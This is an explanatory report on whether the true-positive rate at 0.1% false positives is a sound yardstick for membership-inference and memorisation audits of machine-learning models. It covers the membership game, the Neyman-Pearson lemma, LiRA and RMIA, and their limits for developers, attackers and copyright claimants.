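# Is the true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives the right yardstick for auditing training-data membership and memorisation?

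## What does it mean to test whether a model was trained on a record?

Membership inference means using a trained machine-learning model to judge whether a specific record was in its training data. The record may be a patient's file, a photograph, a news article or a passage from a novel. Researchers call records in the training data members and other records non-members. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to work on genomic privacy in 2008, which other researchers extended to neural networks about eight years later. Developers now run these tests to check their models for privacy leaks, and authors and publishers hope to use them in copyright disputes.

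### Training data, token probabilities and loss

Training data is the collection of examples from which a model learns. An image classifier may learn from tens of thousands of labelled pictures. A language model learns from more text than anyone could read, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models from the Allen Institute for AI that were trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in their main training stage alone. The institute published that text, so anyone can search it for a particular document. Outsiders can't do this for most models, so they must infer from a model's behaviour whether a document was in its training data.

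Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example in which the model sees "So long and thanks for" and assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Pretraining, the long first stage of training, repeats this prediction across the entire corpus and makes small adjustments to the model's weights, its internal numbers, along the way.

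Loss measures how bad a prediction was. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token: about 0.82 if the text above continued with "all", and 2.53 if it continued with "that". The loss on a document is the average over its tokens. Training lowers the loss on the training data, so members tend to end up with a lower loss than they would otherwise have had. Most membership tests rely on this difference, which can be very small. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) reports that showing documents once each to a language model with a billion parameters raised their probability by roughly 2% per token on average, relative to comparable documents left out of training. Texts also differ a great deal in how predictable they are. A standard software licence may have a low loss in a model that never saw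 that particular copy. The stronger tests therefore compare the loss with the loss under a reference model, a second model that the tester trains or obtains to learn how models behave with or without the record.

### The membership game

Researchers define a successful test using a game borrowed from cryptography, between a challenger, who runs the experiment, and an adversary, who does the testing. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes one version as follows.

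1. The challenger draws a training set at random from some population of records and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger flips a coin. On heads, the challenger picks a record from the training set. On tails, the challenger draws a fresh record from the same population, one that is not in the training set.
3. The challenger hands the record to the tester and keeps the coin hidden.
4. The tester may query the model and may draw more records from the population, for instance to train reference models. The tester then guesses heads or tails.
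5. The tester wins if the guess is right.

Someone who ignores the model altogether wins half the time, so any success beyond one half comes from information that the model gives away.

In this game, members and non-members come from the same population; if the members were all old articles and the non-members all new ones, a tester could win by reading the dates. A fair coin decides whether the record is a member, so half the records are members, which is seldom true outside the laboratory. The challenger picks the record at random, so the result is an average over records. *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the published versions of the game and found that apparently minor differences could change what it measures. If someone fixes the record in advance, the game measures that record's exposure. If the adversary may choose the record, the game measures the worst case,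 because a sensible adversary will choose an outlier that the model could hardly have handled without having seen it.

Banaei and colleagues came close to playing this game on a real training run. The Allen Institute had released OLMo 2 1B with its training data and the order in which the data was used, so Banaei's team could repeat the last 50 billion tokens of training with some documents replaced by their own. They assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, matched mainly on source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to include in training, leaving the other out. As the reference, they used the institute's released model, which was trained on the same sequence apart from the substitutions.

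### Counting the errors

A membership test normally gives each record a score, such as the model's loss on that record with the sign reversed. The tester then sets a threshold and labels every record with a higher score as a member. In an invented example, a tester scores 1,000 members and 10,000 non-members and tries three thresholds.

| Threshold | Members flagged (of 1,000) | Non-members flagged (of 10,000) | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
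|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20 | 10 | 2% | 0.1% | 67% |
| Middling | 100 | 100 | 10% | 1% | 50% |
| Lax | 300 | 1,000 | 30% | 10% | 23% |

The true-positive rate (TPR), which statisticians call power, is the share of members that the test flags. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged records that are members, which is 20 out of 30 under the strict threshold.

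Precision depends on the mix of records as well as on the test. If the tester had scored 100,000 non-members of the same kind, the strict threshold would have flagged about 100 of them, and precision would have dropped to 17% even though the true-positive and false-positive rates stayed the same. Carlini and colleagues prefer to judge attacks by these two rates because the share of members in a real population is often unknown. However, one can't tell from the rates alone how far to trust a particular flag.

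A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the FPR as the threshold loosens. Random guessing produces a diagonal line. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises the plot as one number, 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, and equals the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. A score can have a decent AUC and still confidently identify very few members. Banaei and colleagues tested a score that compared the model with a nearly identical one. Its AUC was 0.767, but at a threshold that flagged 1% of non-members, it caught 3.8% of members.

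### Member, memorised, extractable

People who argue about training data often conflate three claims: that a record was in the data, that the model memorised it, and that the right prompt will make the model output it.

Membership is a fact about the training data, so anyone who has the data could check it by searching, given a rule for when two texts count as the same. That rule is hard to write. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, collected training sequences that it could finish word for word from their first half, deleted every exact copy of those sequences from the data, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still finish about 40% of them. Many had near-duplicates that the filter had missed, and some followed patterns, such as counting, that a competent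 model can continue without having memorised them. A stricter filter, which also removed partial matches, reduced the figure to about 1%. So most of the 40% were members under a looser definition. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) adopt such a definition in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, under which a sequence is a member if the data contains anything within a set distance of it. This suits the study of what models retain, but it is less useful to someone who owns one particular copy. In copyright and licensing claims, a positive score can come from other versions of the same content, so it cannot prove that the claimant's own record was in the data (*Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, 2026).

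Memorisation is a property of the model, which Cooper and colleagues loosely define as giving a training sequence an unusually high probability compared with similar text from outside the training data. Extraction also requires someone to get the text out. A model can memorise much more text than anyone could realistically extract. For *The Da Vinci Code* and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, they found evidence of memorisation for 68.5% of the book, but only 12.3% of it would come out verbatim within 100,000 attempts, a limit they chose as realistic.

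Extraction in this sense implies memorisation, and memorisation implies membership under the looser definition, but neither inference holds in reverse. A model can train on a document once and retain too little of it for any test to detect, so failing to extract the text is no evidence that it was absent from the training data. Verbatim output does not always count as extraction either, because a chatbot told to "repeat after me" will reproduce a paragraph written after its training ended.

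A membership test can also succeed on records that are impractical to extract, so a high membership score alone is not a sign that the text is likely to leak. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran LiRA, Carlini and colleagues' likelihood ratio attack, against a model with 140 million parameters. Of the 1,000 records with the highest scores, 713 were members. They could extract none of the 713 with meaningful probability; even the easiest would have needed more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extraction. This was a small model that had seen each record only once, but much larger models do reproduce long passages of famous books.

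### Who runs these tests, and what they can see

A developer auditing its own training algorithm has the data, the code and the weights. It can retrain with and without a record as often as its budget allows, so it can run the membership game more or less literally, and it can choose the records most likely to leak. Because it already knows which records are members, a wrong flag accuses nobody, and the error rates matter as measurements of how much the algorithm leaks. The worst outcome for the people in the data is false reassurance, where a weak test misses leakage that a stronger one would have found. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, worry about the opposite mistake. A developer that overestimates the danger may adopt differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence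 of any single record, and end up with a less accurate model.

An attacker may test membership to learn private facts about someone. If a hospital trains a model on the records of patients with HIV, learning that someone's record was in the training set reveals their diagnosis. Jebreel and colleagues note that the US standards institute NIST and the UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, both treat membership inference as a possible breach of confidentiality, but they doubt that attacks often meet the conditions for a real disclosure. Salem and colleagues distinguish black-box access, which allows only queries, from white-box access to the weights, with grey cases between, such as knowing the architecture. Attackers often also need data similar to the training set to build reference models. False positives are worse for an attacker than misses, because an attacker who misses one person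 can move on to another target, while one who acts on a wrong flag is relying on false information.

A data owner who accuses the maker of a deployed model usually has the least information about it. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) sorts models into proprietary ones, whose makers typically disclose little beyond a cutoff date, the size of the corpus and its main sources; open-weight ones, which anyone can run but whose training data stays private; and the few truly open ones, such as Olmo 3. Hallinan and colleagues point out that the public interface to a proprietary model often returns text without probabilities, which rules out any test that needs the loss. A good reference model is also hard to get. Banaei and colleagues rank the options by how close they come to the same model trained without the document. From furthest to closest, they are no reference at all, a published checkpoint from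 before the last stage of training, a model that the tester trains from the published recipe, and the same model trained without the document, which no real accuser has.

The owner must also convince someone else that the model was trained on the record. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) call the evidence needed a "training data proof" and give *New York Times v. OpenAI* and *Getty Images v. Stability AI* as examples of such disputes. Statistically, the owner has to reject the null hypothesis that the record was not in the training data. A false positive is therefore a false accusation, which is worse than a miss, because a miss only leaves the owner without evidence. Courts have not always needed statistical evidence. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), the judge relied on documents and the company's own admissions and considered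 no technical analysis of the model, as Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) observe in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*. They expect later disputes to lack such admissions.

Since 2021, researchers have increasingly graded membership tests by their TPR at an FPR of 0.1%, whoever the tests are meant for. This is the share of members a test catches when its threshold wrongly flags one non-member in a thousand. In the table above, that figure is 2%. Carlini and colleagues argued for using such low false-positive rates because an attack that reliably exposes even a few people has succeeded. A developer can measure the figure by retraining, an attacker also has to know how many of the candidates are members, and a data owner may be unable to find out the figure at all. Given these differences, is it the right yardstick for auditing membership and memorisation?

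## What does the Neyman-Pearson lemma prove, and what does it assume?

The idea of fixing a false-positive rate and then looking for the test that catches the most members goes back to Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson's 1933 paper, *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. They wrote that statisticians had often settled on a test by "a happy intuition", and they wanted a principle for choosing. They proved that, in one idealised case, a single kind of test does at least as well as every other. This result is now called the Neyman-Pearson lemma, and Carlini and colleagues built LiRA on it.

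### The lemma and its proof

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a record was in a model's training data, and observes x, such as the model's loss on that record or the full list of its weights. Let p₀(x) be the probability of x if the record was not in the training data, and p₁(x) the probability if it was. The lemma assumes the tester knows both distributions exactly. Each hypothesis is then simple, meaning it fixes one probability distribution and leaves nothing to estimate.

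A test is a list of the observations that lead the tester to flag the record. Its FPR is the sum of p₀ over that list, and its TPR is the sum of p₁.

The tester first chooses the highest acceptable FPR, α, and then flags a record whenever the likelihood ratio p₁(x)/p₀(x) exceeds a cutoff k, which is set so that the FPR is exactly α. The lemma proves that no other test with an FPR of α or less has a higher TPR. Statisticians call a test with this property "most powerful" at level α.

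Adding an observation to the list raises the false-positive rate by p₀ and the TPR by p₁, so the tester should start with the observations that have the highest ratio of p₁ to p₀ and stop when the false-positive rate reaches α. To prove this, let R* be the list for the likelihood ratio test and R the list for any other test with a false-positive rate of at most α. Observations on both lists contribute equally to both tests, so we need to compare only the observations that are on one list but not the other.

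1. Every observation on R* alone has a ratio above k. Together, these observations contribute at least k times as much TPR as they cost in FPR.
2. Every observation on R alone has a ratio of k or less. Together, these contribute at most k times as much TPR as they cost.
3. The likelihood ratio test spends the whole budget and the rival spends no more than that. So the observations on R alone cost no more than the observations on R* alone.
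4. It follows that P₁(R alone) ≤ k·P₀(R alone) ≤ k·P₀(R* alone) ≤ P₁(R* alone). Adding back the shared observations, the rival's TPR is no higher.

Neyman and Pearson compared tests with exactly equal FPRs. Modern versions of the lemma, such as the one in lecture notes from LSU, also cover competing tests with a lower FPR.

A small complication arises when only a few distinct observations are possible. In this invented example, a tester can see only how well a model completes a passage.

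| The model's completion | Non-members (of 10,000) | Members (of 10,000) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 5 | 100 | 20 |
| Nearly exact | 20 | 200 | 10 |
| Loosely similar | 975 | 1,700 | 1.7 |
| Unrelated | 9,000 | 8,000 | 0.9 |

An FPR of 0.1% allows 10 wrong flags. Flagging only exact completions produces 5, and flagging nearly exact ones as well produces 25. To reach 10, the tester flags every exact completion and a random quarter of the nearly exact ones, for a TPR of 1.5%. *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* (2024) uses the lemma in this form, with a coin flip to decide cases where the ratio equals the cutoff. An auditor who would rather not flag at random can flag only exact completions and accept a TPR of 1%. With a continuous score, ties almost never happen, so the random step is unnecessary.

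### Two bell curves

Suppose the observation is a single score. Non-members' scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and members' scores follow a normal distribution with mean m > 0 and the same standard deviation. Dividing the members' density by the non-members' density gives a likelihood ratio of exp(ms − m²/2) for a score of s. The ratio rises with s, so flagging high ratios is the same as flagging high scores.

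For an FPR of 0.1%, the threshold is 3.09, because a standard normal variable exceeds 3.09 one time in a thousand. The TPR is the part of the members' curve above 3.09, which is 1 − Φ(3.09 − m), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, give the equivalent formula for the share of members that the best test misses. It produces these figures:

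| Shift m | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 10% FPR | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 9.2% | 38.9% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 13.8% | 37.2% | 76.4% | 0.92 |
| 3 | 46.4% | 75.0% | 95.7% | 0.98 |

With a shift of 1, the AUC is a respectable 0.76, but even the best possible test using only this score catches just 1.8% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, because the score contains very little information at that level. With a shift of 3, a tester could hold both kinds of error to about 7%, yet the TPR at that FPR is still below one half. The shift has to reach about 6 before both error rates can fall to 0.1%.

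Real scores needn't follow this pattern. Two equal bell curves with the same AUC as Banaei and colleagues' score would give a TPR of almost 10% at an FPR of 1%, but the real score had a TPR of 3.8% at that FPR.

### When the curves differ in width

One way to break the pattern is to let members' scores have a different spread. If their standard deviation is v instead of 1, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio becomes

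s²/2 − (s − m)²/(2v²) − ln v.

This is a quadratic in s, so the ratio no longer rises steadily with the score.

Suppose members' scores have mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. Very high scores now come mostly from non-members, whose scores are more spread out. The likelihood ratio peaks at a score of about 1.33. At an FPR of 0.1%, the best test flags only scores between about 1.330 and 1.336, and it catches 0.39% of members. Flagging every score above 3.09 gives the same FPR but catches fewer than 2 members in 100,000, far worse than flagging one record in a thousand at random.

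The loss can also be small. If members' scores have mean 1 and standard deviation 2, the best test flags very low scores as well as very high ones, because non-members seldom produce either. Flagging both raises the TPR only from 14.8% to 15.4%. A tester who knows both curves can avoid the loss in either case by converting each score into its likelihood ratio before setting a threshold. LiRA estimates a separate mean and spread for each curve, which allows this conversion.

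### When no single test is best

Testers rarely know how far training shifts a score. The hypothesis that members' scores follow a bell curve with some mean above 0 is composite, because it allows many distributions. Neyman and Pearson's example was the hypothesis tested by Student's t-test, that a population has a given mean and an unspecified standard deviation.

A tester can sometimes find the best test without the missing knowledge. In the equal-width example, the ratio exp(ms − m²/2) rises with the score s for every positive shift m, so the best test at an FPR of 0.1% has its threshold at 3.09 whatever the value of m. The tester needs m only to predict the TPR. Such a test is called uniformly most powerful because it is most powerful against every distribution the alternative allows.

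The general condition is a monotone likelihood ratio. A family of distributions indexed by one number, such as the mean, meets this condition if, for any two members, the density with the higher index divided by the density with the lower one never falls as the score rises. The Karlin-Rubin theorem then guarantees that a simple threshold on the score is uniformly most powerful. This holds even for a composite null hypothesis that includes every mean at or below 0, because the FPR is highest when the mean is exactly 0.

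The guarantee fails when the shift could go either way. A developer might train a model to avoid reproducing certain books, so that some members score lower than they would have as non-members. The best test flags only high scores for a positive shift and only low scores for a negative one. A threshold at 3.09 catches 1.8% of members when the shift is +1 but about 0.002% when it is −1. Splitting the 0.1% false-positive rate equally between the two tails, by flagging scores above 3.29 or below −3.29, catches 1.1% in both cases. Neither test is better for both shifts, so the choice depends on which shift matters more.

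Neyman and Pearson found no common best test in this case, or in a harder one where the mean and the standard deviation could both vary. As a compromise, they suggested comparing the null hypothesis with whichever alternative fits the data best. They called the resulting critical region "good" but acknowledged that it lacked the unique status of a best one.

### The choice of α

The tester chooses α before the lemma applies, and the proof gives no reason to prefer 0.1% to 1% or 10%. Neyman and Pearson compared this choice to a problem Laplace had considered, which was how many of a court's judges should have to vote against a prisoner to convict him. Whether it is worse to convict an innocent person or to acquit a guilty one depends on the punishment, the danger to the community and current ethical views. They wrote that mathematics could show how to control the two risks, but that the balance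 between them "must be left to the investigator". Neyman (1957) still described α as "totally at the disposal of the experimenter".

The conventional significance levels of 5% and 1% came from outside the lemma. Erich Lehmann (1993), in *The Fisher, Neyman-Pearson Theories of Testing Hypotheses*, credits Ronald Fisher with popularising them. Fisher's 1925 textbook printed tables for selected percentages only, so readers could easily check whether a result passed a given level but had difficulty working out its exact probability. Decades later, Pearson told Neyman that without those tables they would not have come so readily to the idea of controlling the first kind of error.

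Lehmann (1958), in *Significance Level and Power*, objected that a fixed significance level leaves the power "to the mercy of the experiment". With the bell curves, a tester at an FPR of 0.1% misses 98% of members when the shift is 1, but only about 0.005% when it is 7. In the second case, the false-positive rate is about twenty times the miss rate, which is a strange result if the tester chose a strict level because false positives are the worse mistake.

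The choice of α can also decide which of two models appears to leak more. Suppose training raises every member's score by 1 in model A. In model B, 95% of members have the same score distribution as non-members and the other 5% are completely exposed. At an FPR of 0.1%, the best test identifies 1.8% of model A's members and 5.1% of model B's. At 10%, it identifies 39% of A's and 14.5% of B's. No test can improve on these figures, so someone has to decide whether a small leak affecting every member is worse than a complete leak affecting a few.

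The lemma therefore can't justify the 0.1% convention. The justification has to come from the purpose of the audit, including how much harm each kind of error does and how common members are.

If auditors could compute exact likelihood ratios, the choice of α would not affect which test is best, because the exact test's ROC curve lies on or above every other curve at every FPR. Membership tests in use only approximate the ratio, so their curves can cross, and the test with the highest true-positive rate at 0.1% FPR may not have the highest at 10%.

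### Error rates and evidence

An FPR describes how often a rule wrongly flags non-members over many uses. Neyman and Pearson doubted that any test based on probability could, by itself, give valuable evidence about whether one particular hypothesis was true. They instead offered rules of behaviour under which "in the long run of experience, we shall not be too often wrong". Their theory lets a developer predict how many wrong flags to expect across many non-members, but it wasn't designed to tell an author whether a particular novel was in the training data.

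Fisher thought that tests should help a researcher learn from the data at hand. He preferred to summarise the evidence with the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. According to Lehmann (1993), he called the calculation of long-run errors "absurdly academic" because no scientist rejects hypotheses at the same fixed level year after year. He also argued that nobody could calculate the rate of misses from the null hypothesis alone, since that rate depends on an unknown alternative. The disagreement was narrower than this language suggests, as Pearson later accepted that a test was "a means of learning" and thought that he and Neyman had chosen some of their words badly. Even so, Birnbaum (1977) noted that the mathematical theory treats "reject" and "accept" as decisions, and doubted how far this suits the interpretation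 of research data.

A p-value needs only the non-members' distribution, which is convenient for a tester who can't train models on the record. The offline version of LiRA, which needs less compute, measures how unusual the model's confidence would be if the record had been left out. However, the tester needs the likelihood ratio, not just a p-value, to measure how much better membership explains the result than non-membership does.

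A score of exactly 3.09 has a p-value of 0.001 however far training shifts members' scores. If the shift is 1, this score is 13 times as likely to come from a member as from a non-member. With a shift of 3, it is 118 times as likely. But with a shift of 7, it is about 18 times as likely to come from a non-member, because a member would almost certainly have scored much higher. In all three cases, the test flags the record and has an FPR of 0.1%.

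A flag also hides differences between scores. With a shift of 1, a score of 3.1 gives a likelihood ratio of about 13 and a score of 5 gives a ratio of 90, but the rule flags both. An accuser with one record should therefore report the likelihood ratio as well as the error rate, if both distributions are known well enough to calculate it. The odds of membership also depend on how plausible membership was beforehand, so a ratio of 13 does not mean that the odds are 13 to 1. Neyman and Pearson thought that such vague prior grounds belonged in the final judgment, not in the test.

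### From the lemma to a real audit

An exact membership test would use the whole trained model as its observation. It would compare the probability of training producing these weights when the record is in the training data with the probability when it is not. Carlini and colleagues call this test intractable because nobody can write down either distribution. They instead use the model's loss on the record and estimate the distribution of that loss in each case from shadow models.

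When a tester has to estimate the distributions, the lemma no longer guarantees either the stated FPR or the best TPR. Estimation errors matter most in the tails. Suppose a tester believes that non-members' scores have a standard deviation of 1 when it is 1.2. A threshold meant to flag 10% of non-members will flag about 14%, and one meant to flag 0.1% will flag 0.5%, five times the intended rate.

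Reducing the model to a single loss can also discard information. Dong and colleagues state that processing two distributions can never make them easier to tell apart. Neyman and Pearson gave an early example of the resulting loss of power. They tested the spread of a population with a known mean, using five observations and an FPR of 1%. When the true standard deviation was double the hypothesised one, the best test missed the difference 42% of the time, while a test based on the ordinary sample variance, which ignores the known mean, missed it 49% of the time.

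Under some conditions, the optimal membership test needs only the model's loss on the record. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, assumed that training produces weights w with probability proportional to exp(−L(w)/T), where L(w) is the total loss on the training set and T measures the randomness of training. Adding one record to the training set multiplies this expression by exp(−ℓ/T), where ℓ is the loss on that record. The log-likelihood ratio is therefore −ℓ/T plus a constant that does not depend on the weights. On this assumption, a tester with access to the weights has no advantage over one who can only query the model. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) describes another such case, in which including a record shrinks its loss by a roughly fixed factor. The likelihood ratio is then monotone in the loss,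 so a loss threshold is optimal for that record. Both the factor and the power of the test vary between records.

Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) argue in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* that neural networks don't usually meet Sablayrolles and colleagues' assumption. Developers train most networks by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in discrete steps using small batches of data. Sablayrolles and colleagues' formula fits a procedure with carefully designed noise and steps that shrink towards zero. Suri and colleagues derived a likelihood ratio for ordinary stochastic gradient descent and found that it also depends on the gradient of the record's loss and the curvature of the loss around the trained weights. A tester needs the weights to calculate these. Their attack based on this ratio outperformed earlier attacks in simple settings.

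Their derivation also assumes, among other things, that the loss is approximately quadratic near its minimum and that removing one record leaves the curvature and the minimum loss unchanged. They expect this to hold for large training sets unless the record is an outlier, but outliers are often the records that privacy auditors worry about most. So "optimal" in this literature means optimal under a particular model of training.

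The lemma also requires a simple null hypothesis, but "this record was not in the training data" doesn't specify which record was there instead. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023) address this in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*. Their attack, RMIA, is based on imagining many worlds, each with a different replacement record.

1. Divide the probability that the target model gives the record by the average probability that reference models give it.
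2. Do the same for many other records drawn from the population.
3. Count the share of those records whose result is smaller than the target record's, by some chosen margin.
4. Flag the target record if that share is high enough.

On the CIFAR-100 image dataset, with a single reference model, RMIA's AUC was at least 25% higher than LiRA's, and its TPR at zero FPR was about ten times as high. Zarifzadeh and colleagues attribute part of the gain to comparing the record with each replacement separately, whereas LiRA in effect averages over them.

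The lemma limits that explanation. If the replacement is a random draw from a known population, averaging over all possible replacements gives one fully specified distribution, which makes the null hypothesis simple. No test can then beat the exact likelihood ratio in the membership game, with that averaged distribution as the null. RMIA's advantage must therefore come from approximating the ratio better when reference models are scarce. The experiments fit this reading, since RMIA's lead over LiRA widened as the number of reference models fell.

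A data owner auditing a deployed model can't make the null hypothesis simple in this way. The owner doesn't know the population from which the developer drew the training data, and has to allow for training sets that contain near-copies of the record but not the record itself. An FPR calculated for one of these possibilities may be wrong for the others. To guarantee an FPR of at most 0.1%, the owner must set the threshold for the possibility that gives the highest FPR. In the bell-curve example, if the mean for non-members could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, the threshold has to rise from 3.09 to 3.59. The TPR for members with a mean of 1 then falls from 1.8% to about 0.5%.

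## Why do researchers report the true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives?

Before 2021, most researchers graded membership tests by averages. They ran a test on equal numbers of members and non-members, then reported its AUC or its balanced accuracy, the share of records it labelled correctly. Carlini and colleagues argued that neither figure shows whether a tester can identify any member with confidence, which is what a privacy auditor most needs to know. They proposed reporting the TPR at a low FPR instead.

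### What an average can hide

Carlini's team trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a benchmark dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and held out another 25,000 as non-members. The classifier labelled about 92% of new pictures correctly, so it had not badly overfitted. They then ran the simplest membership attack, which flags every record with a loss below some threshold as a member. Its balanced accuracy was about 60%, which looks like a moderate leak.

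However, the attack ranks the pictures with the lowest losses as the most likely members, and only 48% of the lowest 1% were members. The 1% with the highest losses were all non-members. The attack did no better than random guessing at any FPR below 20%, and at 0.1% it identified no members. A tester could use the loss to show that some pictures were not in the training data, but could not use it to confirm that any picture was.

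This happens because the lowest losses belong mostly to easy pictures, members and non-members alike.

Carlini and colleagues also described two hypothetical attacks. Attack A is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random about everyone else. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time about every user. Both have a balanced accuracy of 50.05%, but only Attack A exposes anyone.

Even in this example, it matters which low FPR an auditor chooses. At an FPR of 0.1%, Attack A identifies 0.2% of members, half of them by luck, and Attack B identifies 0.1%. At an FPR of 0.001%, Attack A still identifies about 0.1% of members, but Attack B identifies only 0.001%. Attack A's true-positive rate is twice Attack B's at the higher FPR and about a hundred times Attack B's at the lower one, so an auditor who uses 0.1% could easily overlook a leak that affects one member in a thousand.

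Someone trying to extract training text from a language model generates many candidate passages and uses a membership test to pick out the genuine ones. Missing a few does little harm, but every wrong flag adds a false passage to the results. Balanced accuracy is a poor measure for this purpose because it weights the two kinds of error equally. The AUC is a poor measure because it averages the true-positive rate over every FPR, and more than half of the total comes from FPRs above 50%, where no attacker would use the test because it wrongly flags most non-members.

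The new measure also changed which models appeared vulnerable. Carlini and colleagues found pairs of CIFAR-10 models with the same gap between training and test accuracy, a common sign of overfitting, in which one model was 100 times as vulnerable as the other. Across datasets, the AUC of their attack rose with that gap. But at low FPRs, the attack worked better on CIFAR-10 models than on models trained on ImageNet, a larger image collection, even though the CIFAR-10 models generalised better.

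These are good reasons to look at low false-positive rates when the worry is that someone could confidently expose a few people, but they aren't reasons to choose 0.1% in particular.

### How LiRA works

Carlini and colleagues designed LiRA to do well by this standard. The full version, which they call online, has five steps.

1. Train many shadow models on random samples from the population, with the record in the training data of half of them.
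2. Note the confidence p of each shadow model, meaning the probability it gives to the record's correct label, and convert it to a logit, φ(p) = log(p/(1 − p)).
3. Fit one normal distribution to the logits from models trained with the record and another to the logits from models trained without it.
4. Convert the target model's confidence in the same way. Divide the height of the "with" curve at that point by the height of the "without" curve.
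5. Flag the record if this ratio is above a threshold.

The logit transform makes the distribution of confidences close to normal. Raw confidences lie between 0 and 1 and tend to bunch at the ends. The logit stretches the ends out, so that confidences of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 become 2.2, 4.6 and 6.9.

In an invented example, a target model has a confidence of 0.99 on an unusual picture and 0.998 on an easy one. For the unusual picture, the shadow models' logits average 5 when the picture is in their training data and 2 when it isn't. For the easy picture, the averages are 6.5 and 6. If the logits are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in each case, the likelihood ratio is about 27 for the unusual picture and just under 1 for the easy one. A tester who used only the loss would have judged the easy picture more likely to be a member.

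Training new shadow models for every record would take far too much computation. Carlini and colleagues instead trained 256 models on random halves of the dataset. Each image was in the training data of half the models, so they could use the same models to test every image. A CIFAR-10 model took them about six minutes to train, or roughly 26 hours for all 256.

"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" compared LiRA with earlier attacks. In 2019, Sablayrolles and colleagues used shadow models to set a separate loss threshold for each record, midway between its average loss in models trained with it and in models trained without it. The attack by Long and colleagues makes confident guesses only about outliers.

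| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Balanced accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 0.001% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Long and colleagues | 53.5% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Sablayrolles and colleagues | 56.3% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 2.2% |

By balanced accuracy, the attack by Long and colleagues is the worst of the four. By TPR at 0.1% FPR it comes second.

At the same FPR, LiRA's TPR was 27.6% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and 1.4% on a small GPT-2 language model that the team trained on Wikipedia text from WikiText-103. To see where the CIFAR-10 gain came from, they added LiRA's parts to the loss threshold one at a time. Setting a separate threshold for each picture raised the TPR from 0.0% to 1.7%, adding the logit raised it to 1.9%, and adding the fitted normal curves raised it to 5.6%. Querying the target model with mirrored and shifted copies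 of each picture raised it to 8.4%.

These results come from conditions that favour the attack. The team trained the shadow models and the target on pictures from the same pool, although the attack worked about as well when the shadow models had separate data from the same source. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) found LiRA considerably weaker against models trained with stronger precautions against overfitting.

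The offline version of LiRA takes less compute than the online version. It uses only shadow models trained without the record, so the tester can train them all before knowing which records to test. Carlini and colleagues reported a TPR of 7.1% for the offline version on CIFAR-10, not far below the online figure. But when Zarifzadeh and colleagues ran the published code with 127 shadow models, they got an AUC of 55%, against 72% for the online version with 254. They mention two other teams that also found the offline attack weaker than first reported.

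### How 0.1% became the usual rate

Carlini and colleagues offered 0.1% as an example. They mainly recommended publishing the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes, which give the range from 0.01% to 0.1% as much room as the range from 10% to 100%. They said researchers could also summarise the curve by the TPR at one low FPR, "e.g., 0.001% or 0.1%", but encouraged them always to show the full curve too.

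In one comparison, the attack by Long and colleagues has a higher true-positive rate than the one by Sablayrolles and colleagues at 0.1% false positives, but a lower one at 0.001%. A reader who saw the results at only one of these false-positive rates would draw the wrong conclusion about which attack does better at the other.

The paper probably helped make 0.1% the default. Its main comparison gives results at both 0.1% and 0.001%, but most of the follow-up experiments, on the number of shadow models, mismatched architectures, overfitting and models downloaded from elsewhere, use only 0.1%. That rate is also easier to measure. With 25,000 non-members, it allows 25 false positives, while 0.001% allows fewer than one.

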